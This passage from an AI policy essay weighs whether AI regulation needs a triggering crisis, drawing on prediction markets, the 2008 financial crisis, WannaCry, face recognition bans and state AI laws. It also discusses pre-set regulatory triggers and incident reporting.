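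With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the questions that expire around the new year will probably resolve no. That wouldn't show that 30% was a bad estimate, since an event with a 30% chance fails to happen seven times in ten. Comparing the sites is more informative. Metaculus, with 820 forecasters, would also have counted an executive order, so its probability should have been higher than those of the two betting markets, but it was lower. Polymarket had only about $1,900 on offer to trade against, so one trader could move the price.

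Mythos also appeared between the Kalshi and Polymarket readings, and traders rated a statute no more likely afterwards. The sites' rules differ slightly, so this is only weak evidence that traders thought Mythos raised the chances of a statute only slightly.

### The dispute over warning shots

In AI safety, a "warning shot" is a harmful event that might prompt action before a catastrophe. The dispute over how much to rely on warning shots matters because people who expect one to work may put off other efforts.

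Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) compare three crises in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published by the London think tank Chatham House. They argue that binding international rules may become possible only after a crisis, and that the rules last if institutions are ready beforehand.

The 2008 financial crisis hit every large economy at once, and central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to respond. Governments turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board and agreed the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little international rule-making followed, because no international body had authority over the problem.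 Governments improvised national responses to the COVID-19 pandemic, which Wilkinson and colleagues treat as a cautionary tale.

Wilkinson and colleagues picked three crises for their variety, so the cases can suggest why some responses work, but not how often crises lead to rules. They credit the WannaCry attack with clarifying which targets states should leave alone, but a footnote dates the United Nations norms on this to as early as 2015, before the attack, which weakens that case. Even the 2008 financial crisis produced American law slowly. The president signed the Dodd-Frank Act on bank regulation on 21 July 2010, 674 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, which is close to the lags for the Take It Down Act and SB 243.

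The AI record fits the argument about preparation fairly well, though better on how quickly governments act than on how long their rules last. The FCC could rule on cloned voices within 17 days of the fake Biden calls because it already had a 1991 statute and an open inquiry. The White House had no procedure for Mythos, so it improvised a ban and lifted it within weeks. But most of the lasting rules, such as San Francisco's ban and the European limits on live face recognition, came from legislatures that were not responding to a crisis.

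Others doubt that a useful warning shot will come at all. Many of them share the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an immediate halt to frontier AI development. They think an event would be useful only if it were sudden, vivid and surprising, and happened while there was still time to act. People would also have to blame AI for it and turn against further development, rather than call for more AI as a defence, and somebody would need to have a workable proposal ready.

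An engineered pandemic would be vivid enough to draw policy attention, but scientists still have not settled where COVID-19 came from, so AI's part in a future outbreak might be impossible to prove. Governments would also want AI to help develop vaccines. A cyberattack on infrastructure may draw attention only if ordinary people feel its effects. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, caused petrol queues and prompted the White House to get involved. A 2015 attack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours got little attention outside the security field.

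The events already described can be graded against the most important of these tests. The grades are a matter of judgement.

| Event | Vivid to the public | Clearly due to AI | Backlash against the technology | Proposal ready | Binding result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams's arrest | Yes | Partly, as detectives also failed | Yes, but not from Detroit's council majority | Yes | Court settlement four years later |
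| Fake nudes of schoolgirls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, from state laws | Take It Down Act |
| Mythos | No | Yes | Mixed, as some officials wanted access | No | Ban lasting weeks |
| Hugging Face breach | No | Yes | Mixed, because of China | Yes | No statute by December |
| Cryptography disclosure | No | Yes | No | Yes | Faster move under existing orders |

The doubters are right that the backlash was mixed after both Mythos and the breach. The backlash against face recognition was also mixed, since crime in New Orleans pushed the council towards the software.

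An incident can probably lead to limits on a technology that didn't cause it, if campaigners have already made the case for those limits. George Floyd's murder helped put limits on face recognition into a national police bill, although the software played no part in the killing.

However, the doubters ask whether an event will stop the most dangerous development in time, not whether it will produce some rule. No event in this record stopped any technology's development, and the face recognition companies kept improving their software throughout the years of bans, so the record cannot refute the doubters.

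Some people are more hopeful and think politicians will act on AI without a disaster. They argue that AI differs from other hazards because it could kill the politicians too, and that once politicians understand this, they will treat it like a threat of war. Governments understood the danger of atomic bombs before anyone had exploded one.

Some evidence supports this. The ACLU's test turned Jimmy Gomez from an indifferent congressman into an active one on face recognition, and California passed SB 53 without any AI catastrophe. But Gomez's personal stake led to attention, not a federal law. The nuclear comparison is also evidence against it, since the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to disarm after the Second World War but could not agree on how.

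Fear of AI may well spread, but politicians who share it still have to agree on the wording of a law, and in September 2026 the president did not share that fear.

### Fixing the trigger in advance

Policymakers can depend less on events by deciding beforehand what will trigger a response. Bank regulation has worked like this since the 2008 crisis. Regulators score the largest banks, and any bank whose score passes a set threshold automatically faces closer supervision, planning duties and a demand for extra capital. These measures can therefore take effect before a bank fails.

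Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers for AI, such as systems completing several-week software projects on their own, or AI doing more than half of AI research. Reaching one would require officials to revise their plans, a weaker consequence than the banks face. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to define the conditions for emergency powers before a crisis, subject to democratic control.

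Face recognition shows that public review can be delayed when no trigger is set in advance. A law requiring a review once the best miss rate in NIST's database searches fell below 1% would have triggered one by 2018, before any city had passed a ban and whether or not campaigners were ready.

The main objection is that politicians and companies can revise or ignore a threshold. Biden's reporting threshold lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it. Virginia's 98% rule set no limit on false matches, and it expired after four years. Under SB 53 each company writes its own capability thresholds and can rewrite them.

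Tests also become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues report that AI systems often reach top scores on leading benchmarks within two years, and that test questions leak into training data. A threshold tied to one test may then trigger for the wrong reason or stop measuring anything.

A trigger is hard to ignore when it is written into a statute, an outside body does the measuring and the consequence follows without a new decision. The bank rules come close to this. The European Union's compute threshold is in a statute and has survived, but regulators rely on developers' own figures. Fixed triggers make the next event less important, but governments may still need an event to adopt them, and for banks it took a global crisis.

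Incident reporting is easier to pass, as SB 53 showed, because it requires companies to provide information but does not limit what they build. It also addresses the problem that officials see only what developers choose to disclose. Its weakness is that officials do not have to act on a report, just as they did not have to act on public testimony in Detroit.

Reporting rules can also mislead forecasters, because when more companies must report, the number of known incidents will rise even if AI systems do no more harm than before. A forecaster who mistakes that rise for growing danger will overestimate future legislation. Dividing the count by some measure of use would help, as it does with self-driving cars.

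### Where face recognition is a poor guide

The cities that banned face recognition restricted their own employees, so the company that makes the software lost one customer with each ban. A rule on developing frontier models would limit what a handful of very rich companies may build. The early bans passed where police had little to give up, and no frontier developer is in that position. Some developers, such as OpenAI, have asked for federal rules, but a company can support a national standard and still fight the parts that would be expensive for it.

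Campaigners could also try thousands of cities, so they could fail in St. Louis and succeed in Oakland, whose ban other councils could then copy. A national rule on AI development has to pass both chambers of Congress and usually needs the president's signature, so campaigners can't build it up from local wins in the same way.

Foreign competition also mattered much less for the city face recognition bans. Nobody warned San Francisco that its ban would help China get ahead, whereas senators raised China at the first hearing on the Hugging Face breach. Wilkinson and colleagues think rivalry with China makes binding international limits close to impossible without a crisis, and the city bans provide no evidence for or against that view.

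Capability gains are also harder to track in frontier AI. Forecasters could follow face recognition's falling error rates in NIST's reports, but the companies that build frontier models hold most of the evidence about them. Forecasters may learn of a new capability only after the government does, as the cryptography disclosure showed.

State legislatures are probably a closer guide, because they can bind private companies and have already bound some frontier developers. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 634 state AI bills in 2024, of which 99 became law, and 1,208 in 2025, of which 144 did. Those pass rates, 16% and 12%, are roughly ten times the rate for all federal bills in the last full Congress. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counts one state AI law in 2016 and 131 in 2024. Its 2024 total is higher than MultiState's because the two groups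 count differently.

Only a few of these laws, such as SB 53 in California and SB 315 in Illinois, put duties on the largest developers. Congress could also override some of them, whereas no federal bill would have overridden San Francisco's face recognition ban. A binding federal law on frontier AI could therefore leave developers with fewer duties than they had before, so a forecast that one will pass does not imply stricter rules.
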